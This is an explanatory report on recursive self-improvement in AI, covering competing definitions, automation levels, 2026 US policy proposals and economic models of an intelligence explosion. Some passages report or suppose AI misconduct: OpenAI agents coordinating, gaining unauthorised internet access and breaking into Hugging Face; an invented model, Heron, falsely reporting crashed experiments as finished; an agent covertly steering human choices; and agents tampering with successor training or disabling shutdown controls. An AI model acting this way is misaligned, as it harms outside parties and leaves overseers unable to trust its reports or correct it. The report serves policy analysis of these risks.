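# Safety testing, common standards and government oversight of frontier AI companies before recursive self-improvement

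## Frontier AI companies, their regulators and the proposals of 2026

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. During 2025 and 2026 these companies began using their existing models to do much of the work of building new ones. This could become what is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better successors, which in turn build better ones. Sources differ on how much human involvement the term allows. Lawmakers, academics and the companies themselves have proposed safety tests, common standards and government access to company practices, which they want in place before AI systems build their successors without people.

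The main worry is that AI could speed up its own development enough to compress years of progress into months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call this an "intelligence explosion" in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, co-wrote the paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, among others. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but still want governments to prepare urgently. OpenAI takes a similar position in *Research acceleration* (2026). It reports that it is working toward an automated AI researcher, but concedes that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs, builds, tests and approves its successor with no human involved.

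### How a frontier model is made

A model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that training adjusts until the network produces useful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of general-purpose AI, divides this process into stages, which overlap in practice.

Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

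Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, so the model can practise on huge numbers of problems without a person grading each one. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power when they are used. A model can therefore become much more capable after pretraining ends, which complicates any rule about when to test it.

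During post-training, developers alternate between training and testing a model until the results meet their specification. Frontier companies also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Each result applies only to the version of the model tested.

The next stage is deployment, which can be internal or external. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model, often before the public can and sometimes without any public release. External deployment usually gives users access through an app or a programming interface, though some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. After release, developers monitor and update the model.

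Internal deployment is the stage that matters most for RSI and the one outsiders know least about. Chan and colleagues point out that systems capable of automating AI research are used inside the companies first, so much of that research could be automated without anyone outside knowing. Internal use can also harm outsiders, and a rule that applied only at public release would not cover it. In an incident that came to light in July 2026, OpenAI had given cybersecurity tests to roughly 1,200 internal agents that were meant to work separately. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

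### Where AI agents work in the sequence

An AI agent is a model with added software that lets it plan, use tools such as a web browser or command line, and work through many steps without a person prompting each one. OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday.

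People at OpenAI still choose the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic describes much the same division of labour in *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 account of its own progress toward RSI. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. Agents also work on training runs. After an ordinary upgrade made tens of thousands of training jobs fail, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and Claude took about two hours to trace the failures to one little-known debugging setting and confirm a fix. In a safety research project Anthropic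 published in April, agents proposed and ran all the experiments, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic considers judgment the largest remaining gap, especially in choosing which goals are worth pursuing.

Both companies warn against reading too much into these counts. Lines of code measure quantity, and OpenAI notes that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the new bottleneck. The figures are better evidence of where agents are used than of how much they speed up research.

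### Companies, government bodies and outside evaluators

The American companies that recur in the proposals are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of strong models, so no rule about access can restrict those models. Anthropic and OpenAI have been the most vocal in calling for attention to RSI. When Anthropic released its June figures, Clark told Axios (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026) that the company wanted lawmakers to know about the subject before they started hearing the term in earnest.

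The US government's testing and standards body for AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would still evaluate safety but pay more attention to AI's commercial potential, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The present name matches the term the administration has used since September 2026, when President Trump ordered that AI be called "super intelligence", as Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. In CAISSI's documents, "SI"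 means AI in general, including ordinary systems.

CAISSI's powers are modest. Its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says it will make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, and help industry write voluntary standards. It will focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons; the examples do not include automated AI research. The description mentions no power to compel a company to hand over a model or to block a release. Even so, CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that include testing before deployment.

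Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a second federal channel through the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section establishing it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

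The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's counterpart to CAISI, tests advanced models, studies safeguards and has carried out joint work with CAISI. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Its authority therefore rests on binding law, while the British and American institutes depend mainly on agreement with the companies.

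The best-known evaluators outside government are METR and Apollo Research. Apollo specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, measures how long and how difficult a task AI agents can complete, and has run pilot risk assessments with several large companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited step-by-step reasoning, which is unusually deep access for an outsider. This access depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of the four could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

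### Testing, standards and transparency

The proposals of 2026 call for testing, standards and transparency, which public debate often conflates. Testing is meant to show whether a particular model is dangerous, a standard defines what counts as safe enough, and transparency lets people outside the company learn what is happening inside it.

An invented model, Heron, illustrates the difference. Its developer has used it internally for four months to write training code for the next model, and now plans to sell access to Heron.

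Suppose an outside laboratory tests Heron for two weeks before the public release. In 3 of 500 long research tasks, Heron reports an experiment as finished when it has crashed. The test is competent and the finding is correct, but there is no agreed rule on whether 3 in 500 is tolerable in a model that writes training code. The developer therefore decides alone, with a launch date already set. Nobody tells the laboratory about the four months of internal use, and by the time of the test, code written by Heron is already in its successor.

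A common standard without testing or outside oversight leaves a different gap. Suppose the companies agree that a model may file at most 1 false report in 1,000 tasks, and that a person must read every change that a model above that rate makes to training code. Heron's developer writes the rule into its safety framework, the published document that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. But nobody measures Heron's rate, and nobody outside the company can check whether anyone reads its code changes, so Heron keeps filing false reports at six times the limit even though the standard is good.

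Or the developer might be candid and publish every month the share of new code that Heron writes (85 percent), the share of Heron's changes that a person reads (one in ten) and every incident its monitors catch. A regulator would learn a lot about the company from these reports, but still couldn't say whether Heron can slip a flaw past the monitors, because nobody has tried to make it do so. There is also no agreed minimum for the share of changes that a person should read.

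Proposals give the three demands different weight. Executive Order 14409 is mostly about testing, and only for cyber abilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), starts with transparency, in the form of outside evaluators who have continuing, employee-like access to a company. It puts common standards second because they require the companies to coordinate. OpenAI's request to Congress, summarised in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), covers testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports and an evaluation of alignment (how well a model follows human intentions) that a model must pass before deployment. This evaluation depends on a standard, because somebody has to decide what result counts as a pass and whether "deployment" includes the company's own use.

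### Timeline

- 1966: The British mathematician I. J. Good publishes *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, on machines that design better machines.
- 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.
- June 3, 2025: The US Department of Commerce announces that the US AI Safety Institute will become CAISI.
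- July 2025: The European Commission publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers.
- December 2025: New York enacts the RAISE Act, a safety and reporting law for frontier AI developers.
- May 2026: METR publishes its first Frontier Risk Report.
- June 2, 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with voluntary government access to covered frontier models.
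- June 4, 2026: Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself* and supports building the option of a verifiable slowdown.
- July 2026: OpenAI and Hugging Face disclose the break-in by OpenAI's agents.
- September 2026: Chan and colleagues call for mandatory visibility into the automation of AI research.
- September 6, 2026: OpenAI publishes internal measurements of research automation and backs compulsory public tracking of progress toward RSI.
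- September 9, 2026: OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national safety rules.
- September 2026: Amodei proposes a three-step plan for slowing the growth of AI capabilities.
- September 29, 2026: Technology executives sign a voluntary framework at the White House, and President Trump renames AI "Super Intelligence".
- October 2026: METR independently assesses how far AI has accelerated research at Anthropic.
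- December 2026: CAISSI is taking public comment, until February 22, 2027, on NIST's draft practices for evaluating how much AI adds to what people can do.

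## What counts as recursive self-improvement

Frontier AI companies and lawmakers use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in different senses. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that RSI was "starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic, and linked to the company's article *When AI builds itself*. That article defines RSI as AI fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and adds, "We are not there yet." The two statements can both be true because Amodei was describing a process in which AI does a growing part of the work of building AI, while the article describes where that process could end. If lawmakers used the term without specifying which meaning they intended, the law might apply to every frontier company today or to none.

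### Definitions that leave room for people

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives about the loosest definition in use: "when AI systems help train their successors". Using a model to filter training data or grade a newer model's answers would qualify. As Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, companies already do both, so by this definition RSI has already begun.

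OpenAI's broad sense of RSI also requires that the more capable systems AI helps develop can contribute to further advances, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A model that helped build a better image generator wouldn't count, because an image generator can't do AI research. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that RSI could occur "even while people remain involved". OpenAI uses "full RSI" for a later stage. It says people still set its research priorities and decide what to deploy, so full RSI is not happening there today.

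Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more cautious in June 2025, when he called researchers' use of AI to help develop better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" (Fortune, 2025). In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, treats RSI as a future stage that AI could reach at the current speed of progress. Pachocki thinks the hard part is getting there while keeping people in the improvement process. On this view, people's continued participation would not show that RSI had yet to arrive.

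*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) distinguishes autonomous self-improvement from "co-improvement", in which people and AI do research together. It argues that joint research would be easier to inspect and steer, and that a fully autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal that took no account of human needs. OpenAI could call this kind of joint research RSI, but the paper presents it as the safer alternative to RSI.

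### Definitions that exclude people

By Anthropic's definition, RSI arrives when a system is *capable* of building its own successor. Clark (2026), who co-wrote the Anthropic article, uses a similar test in *Automating AI Research*. Clark calls it "no-human-involved AI R&D", meaning a system powerful enough that it could plausibly build its successor autonomously, and puts the chance of this by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. Under either definition, a company with such a system has reached the milestone even if people still control every release.

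*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines RSI by what the system does. AI must propose, implement, evaluate and integrate changes to itself or its successor, all without people. If engineers still chose which changes went into the next model, the system would not meet the integration condition, however well the AI did the rest. The definition also covers a model that modifies itself while in use, which a definition that mentions only successors might miss.

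### Handoff

Apollo Research has proposed a separate term, "Handoff", for the transfer of work and authority from humans to AI agents inside a company (Pistillo et al.). Handoff is complete when AI agents develop their successors "without any human direction, execution, review, or authorization".

They divide Handoff into three components. Work execution includes writing research code, preparing training data and supplying the rewards used in post-training. Review means checking the agents' work and watching for harmful behaviour, a job that companies increasingly give to other AI systems. Decision-making covers direction-setting (choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run) and authorisation. Authorisation means approving decisions that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as starting an expensive training run, deploying a model internally or weakening the oversight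 of agents. Of the three components, decision-making has shifted to AI the least so far.

Handoff differs from Anthropic's version of RSI because it requires authority as well as capability. A company might have a model that could build its own successor but refuse to let it. It might also give agents power over review and decisions before they were good enough to replace its researchers. Pistillo and colleagues also worry about this second possibility, because an agent with hidden goals could tamper with its successor's training or tests long before full RSI. They therefore want governments to track the separate components rather than wait until no humans are involved.

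Handoff has a very strict end point. It would be incomplete if one executive still had to approve each large training run, even if agents did everything else. The term is useful for describing a company's direction, but the completion of Handoff would be a poor trigger for a first warning.

### How the proposed laws describe it

The federal proposals differ in what they try to define. Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, gave CNBC a summary of the planned Human Control Over AI Act in late September. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the act would cover models that "recursively self-improve" and models that, acting by themselves, alter their basic goals or the controls meant to contain them or shut them down. The account gives no conditions for recursive self-improvement, so it leaves open whether a model must do all the research itself and whether human sign-off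 would exempt the model.

The part about controls is easier to apply, because an inspector with access to the logs could establish whether a model had changed its own shutdown mechanism. But changing controls is a different danger from building a successor, since an agent could disable its shutdown mechanism without becoming more capable, and a pipeline could produce better models every week while leaving every control intact.

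Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition does not depend on how a system was developed, so it would include a superintelligent model built entirely by people and exclude an automated research process that produced only weak models. That may be an advantage for a legislator worried about powerful AI from any source, but it provides no test for whether RSI is under way.

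A more modest proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act from Reps. George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would have the federal government track AI self-improvement. In the announcement from Rep. Whitesides's office, Harrigan describes AI as beginning to play a role in "building the next generation of AI itself", which is close to Amodei's sense of the term. A broad definition suits a monitoring bill, which is meant to detect the process before it is complete. It would be a serious problem in a ban, because it would cover ordinary coding assistance.

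### Why the definitions disagree

Most of the disagreement is about how much of the work AI does, whether people still approve it, and whether progress speeds up as a result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) makes much the same distinctions. It proposes separate metrics for the extent of automation, its effect on AI progress and its effect on human oversight, since none of these can substitute for the others.

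Willison counts AI development as recursive self-improvement if AI makes some contribution to it, while Ginns and colleagues count it only if AI does all of the work without human involvement. Amodei puts more weight on speed, saying that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

A high share of automated work need not produce a proportionate increase in speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that both Anthropic and Apollo apply to AI research, explains why. Suppose AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, while people do the rest at their old pace. If the steps follow one another, the whole process speeds up by

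1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 90 percent of the work ten times as fast, and people do the rest at their usual speed, research as a whole goes about 5.3 times as fast. If AI did its share instantly, research would go at most 10 times as fast, or 100 times if that share were 99 percent. Real research is more complicated, because some steps run in parallel and the mix of work changes, but the calculation shows why a company has most to gain from removing people when only a few human steps remain. Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude has written more code.

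Faster progress does not establish RSI either, because a company can speed up by buying more chips. Even when AI is responsible, the gain might come only once. Turing Post asks whether the gains make the next round of research more effective, which the word "recursive" requires.

AI self-improvement is recursive in the sense that worries people only if each generation of models speeds up development of the next. If a generation takes 12 months to develop, an AI tool that permanently halves that time would give a new generation every 6 months. If each generation instead halved the time needed for the next, development would take 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5, and any number of generations would fit within 24 months. In practice, limits on computing power or the time that experiments take would interrupt this series.

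### The automation scale, AL0 to AL5

"How much of the work AI does" is itself vague, because a model can help with a task in very different ways. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho offer a scale in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The paper is named after O\*NET, a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. It splits the work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Anthropic and Apollo now use the same levels.

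The table applies the scale to a single task, dealing with a training run that has started to fail. The examples are invented.

| Level | What AI contributes | The failing training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | An engineer finds and fixes the fault alone. |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional convenience, with no change in how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means. |
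| AL2, assists | A real speed-up on parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI sorts the logs and suggests causes, which the engineer investigates. |
| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks of work under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | The engineer tells AI which causes to test, reads the results and chooses a fix. |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves | The engineer asks AI to get the run working, then approves the repair it proposes. |
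| AL5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | AI notices the fault, repairs it and continues the run. |

At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), the engineer has to understand the problem well enough to divide it up and put the answers together. At AL4 ("AI leads"), the engineer can state a goal and judge the result, which takes less time but gives less insight into how the AI got there. Claude's two-hour search for the setting that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs looks like AL4, because the engineer supplied little more than some text and access to the cluster.

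Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that more than 90 percent of its AI research and engineering is at AL3 or above. People still make the decisions at AL3, so this does not mean that AI does 90 percent of the research by itself. Anthropic reports no measured subset of the work at AL5.

A company-wide share can also understate automation. Suppose a company has 20 equally large lines of research, with every task at AL5 in one line and at AL3 in the other 19. Only 5 percent of the company's work is fully autonomous, but one line of research runs without people. If that line is training the next model, the 5 percent matters far more than its size suggests. Pistillo and colleagues would flag such a line earlier, once every task in it reaches AL4.

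RSI is also not the same as AL5 on every task. Epoch AI allows "little or no" human involvement at AL5, while a completed Handoff allows none. The task list also leaves out some decisions that matter for safety, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents, as Pistillo and colleagues note. Some human tasks may disappear without being automated. Denain and colleagues give the example of writing a memo to summarise results, which AI systems may not need if they can communicate in other ways. They call their ratings quite subjective and regard the list as a first attempt. The scale is better for describing who does what on a known task than for identifying when RSI begins.

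### Four hard cases

*AI writes 90 percent of the code, but people choose the experiments.* This is roughly Anthropic's situation in late 2026. It meets the broad definitions, and Amodei's if the coding help speeds up progress, but not the strict ones, because the people who choose the experiments are still directing the research.

The boundary is less clear when people choose only the problem. In Anthropic's April safety project, agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential in around a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours. But Anthropic had given them a question with a clear measure of success, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents worked autonomously on an assigned problem,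 which is less than running a research programme.

*AI runs a whole post-training loop on a small model.* Suppose an agent writes the training examples, sets the rewards, trains the small model, tests it and starts again. The loop looks closed because no person intervenes. In March 2026, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy released a similar program, AutoResearch, though it is for model training generally. Brooke (2026) describes it as 630 lines of code that run on one graphics processor. An agent changes the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether its errors have fallen, and keeps or discards the change.

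An AI agent that finds better ways to train a small model does not improve itself, and the small model cannot take over its job. The process would be recursive only if the agent's discoveries carried over to the large model that powers the next agent. Results from small models can therefore be misleading. Anthropic asks each new Claude to speed up code that trains a small model, and by April 2026 the best result was about 52 times faster than the starting code. The company warns against reading this as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

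*A person signs off every new generation without understanding it.* AI does everything else. Anthropic and Clark would presumably count this as RSI, since the system can design and develop its successor. Ginns and colleagues would not, because a person is involved. Handoff would be incomplete because a person still authorises the result.

Whether human sign-off works depends on the person signing. Ginns and colleagues want a human to approve any successor before it is created or promoted, as a brake between generations, and they add independent monitors and an outside review panel. Without those additions, the brake may be weak. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had covertly favoured. A regulator would learn more by planting flawed proposals and counting how many the approvers reject than by checking that every form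 was signed.

*A program tunes training settings automatically.* Developers have long used scripts for this, which might try 200 combinations of settings, such as how far each training step adjusts the weights, and keep the combination that gives the fewest errors. People choose the settings, the ranges and the measure of success, and the script gets no better at searching. None of the research definitions above should count this as RSI. AutoResearch also tries changes and keeps what works, but its agent can rewrite the training code, so people have not fixed all the options in advance. A statute that covered any software that improves a model "without human intervention" would apply to both the script and AutoResearch.

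The table applies each definition as worded. "If it carries over" means that methods found on the small model go into a more capable model that can help with later research. The table leaves out Sanders and Casar because their test depends only on what the finished system can do.

| Definition | AI writes 90% of the code | AI post-trains a small model | Sign-off without understanding | Automatic tuning |
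|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | Yes | If it carries over | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's broad sense, from Help Net Security | Yes | If it carries over | Yes | No |
| Amodei | Yes, if progress speeds up | If it carries over and progress speeds up | Yes, if progress speeds up | No |
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes | No |
| Clark | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ginns and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Completed Handoff, from Pistillo and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
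| Khanna's summary, from Stan | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |

Human sign-off is the most awkward case for legislators. If a ban applied only to AI development "without human involvement", a company could comply by paying someone to approve whatever the system produced. A definition based on capability would close that loophole, but someone would then have to show that a model could build its successor before it had done so, which is much harder than showing that no human approved the work.

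## The argument for acting before recursive self-improvement

Governments could avoid the problem of definition by waiting until a model had plainly built its own successor. Chan and colleagues think that would be too late. Their case for acting earlier, combined with related work on how governments could lose the ability to intervene, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Automating AI research and development (R&D) could greatly accelerate AI progress.
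2. Such an acceleration would outrun human oversight and lawmaking.
3. The warning signs would appear first inside the companies.
4. Rules and institutions take longer to build than the time that remains.
5. Governments therefore need visibility into the companies, and powers to intervene, before the acceleration starts.

The argument depends on all four premises. If progress accelerated slowly enough for legislators to keep up, for example, they could wait for better evidence before choosing their rules. The argument can hold even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely, because a government might reasonably prepare for a 10 percent chance of one if the burden of preparing were small.

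### Returns to research effort

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on research that would take a person a working day. If models matched expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands. The automated researchers would also improve the software they run on, so their number would keep growing.

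A growing workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. The supplement to the paper puts both effects into one equation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of effective research labour. λ measures how much additional labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress speeds up only if λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues express this comparison as the ratio r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort.

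If r is exactly 1, the additional researchers cancel out the growing difficulty, and software quality keeps doubling at regular intervals. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI does all the work. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals are wide, and only the one for language models lies entirely above 1: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

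Chan and colleagues average the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and so an r of about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. They assume 4.5 months for the first doubling, based on how fast software improvements have been making training more efficient. A tenfold speed-up needs about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine, which take

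4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

AI would then progress as much in about five weeks as it does in a year today. The 17 months begin when AI has taken over all the research, not now.

The table sets this case beside two invented ones with the same β and the same first doubling.

| Time taken, in months | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r ≈ 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
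| Second doubling | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Third doubling | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Ninth doubling | 13.8 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| All nine | 76 | 40.5 | 17 |

Small differences in r matter a lot, and nobody can yet measure r well enough to say which column applies. Papers are a poor measure of research effort, because language models also draw on ideas from computer vision and other fields. The historical data also come from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips, so some of the apparent software progress may have come from more computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a reconstruction of training methods from 2012 to 2023 in which efficiency rose almost 7,000-fold, but changes that help equally at any scale contributed only about a 2.6-fold gain. If that is right, r could be much lower once the supply of chips stops growing.

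Estimates of r may also be too low. Most leave out improvements made after pretraining, and they treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although a brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

Tadepalli addresses this last problem by separating capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work a given number of chips can do on those tasks). Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs, both returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since published estimates of efficiency progress alone differ by a factor of ten.

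### Compute, data and other frictions

The worked example assumes that only the difficulty of finding ideas slows research. Its most serious omission is computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company that suddenly had 20 million automated researchers would not have 20 million times the chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether research labour can replace experiments. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which is above 1 when companies can easily swap one for the other. Companies used much more computing power per employee as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that labour could replace a good deal of computing power.

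But frontier models were growing too, so an experiment at close to frontier scale needed more and more chips. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated the elasticity at about zero. On that reading, more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help much either, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for frontier training runs in the same proportion.

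The data are too limited to show which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one press report on how OpenAI divided its computing budget between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The answer depends largely on whether small experiments can predict what works in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and automated researchers might get better at it.

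Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case in which labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If only labour grows, r has to be multiplied by labour's share of research spending, which they put at about a third. Their estimate of r for language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and their other estimates also fall below 1. Millions of automated researchers might still produce a large jump in progress when first put to use, but each later doubling would take longer.

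Software progress can also accelerate a lot before a bottleneck limits it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case in which labour and computing power are mild complements, with an elasticity of about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then speed up software progress only about 30-fold, but that is still three times the speed-up in the worked example.

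A shortage of data is less of a problem for AI research than for many other subjects. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. But models can practise mathematics and coding without new text, and an agent doing AI research can likewise test a change and see whether it improves training. Experiments in biology are slower and more expensive, so an AI that improves very quickly at AI research might improve much more slowly at medicine.

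Tasks that resist automation could limit overall progress, as Amdahl's law implies. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* concludes that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this limit. Tadepalli's figures suggest how fast that automation might be. By METR's measurements, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that previously only people could do. If only people could do half the work today, their share would fall to 20 percent after one doubling and 8 percent after two. The estimate depends on long tasks being difficult mainly because of their length, but choosing a research direction may be difficult for other reasons.

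Finally, frontier training runs can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies what happens if the time needed to go once around the loop, called the generation time, can't fall below some minimum. Many economic models predict that AI would improve without limit by a particular date. Ord proves that this can't happen with a fixed generation time, no matter how large the gain from each generation. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. Ord considers it quite plausible that progress would speed up as AI shortened the generation time, continue at a much faster but steady rate, and eventually level off. Long training runs would therefore make an intelligence explosion less extreme, but a government would still have to deal with it.

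Some observers expect less dramatic change. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that AI is becoming more reliable at a broad range of tasks, not superhuman at a few, and that it will improve software work without transforming it. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics. The arrival of reasoning models caused this acceleration, so it is evidence against smooth progress but not evidence that AI had begun to speed up AI research.

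AI researchers were divided even before the recent gains. In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave the intelligence explosion argument a 41 to 60 percent chance of being broadly correct. But the median respondent saw only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of matching them at every task.

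The evidence supports the first premise as a claim about what could happen, but not much more. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) review the ways an acceleration might stall, including shortages of data, chips and experiments. They don't find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues add that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed to start one.

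### Oversight at a faster pace

In the worked example, a company's safety team would at first have four and a half months to study each doubling of software quality. After nine doublings, it would have about twelve days. If a legislature took a year to pass a bill, the law would apply to systems that no longer resembled the ones its members had debated.

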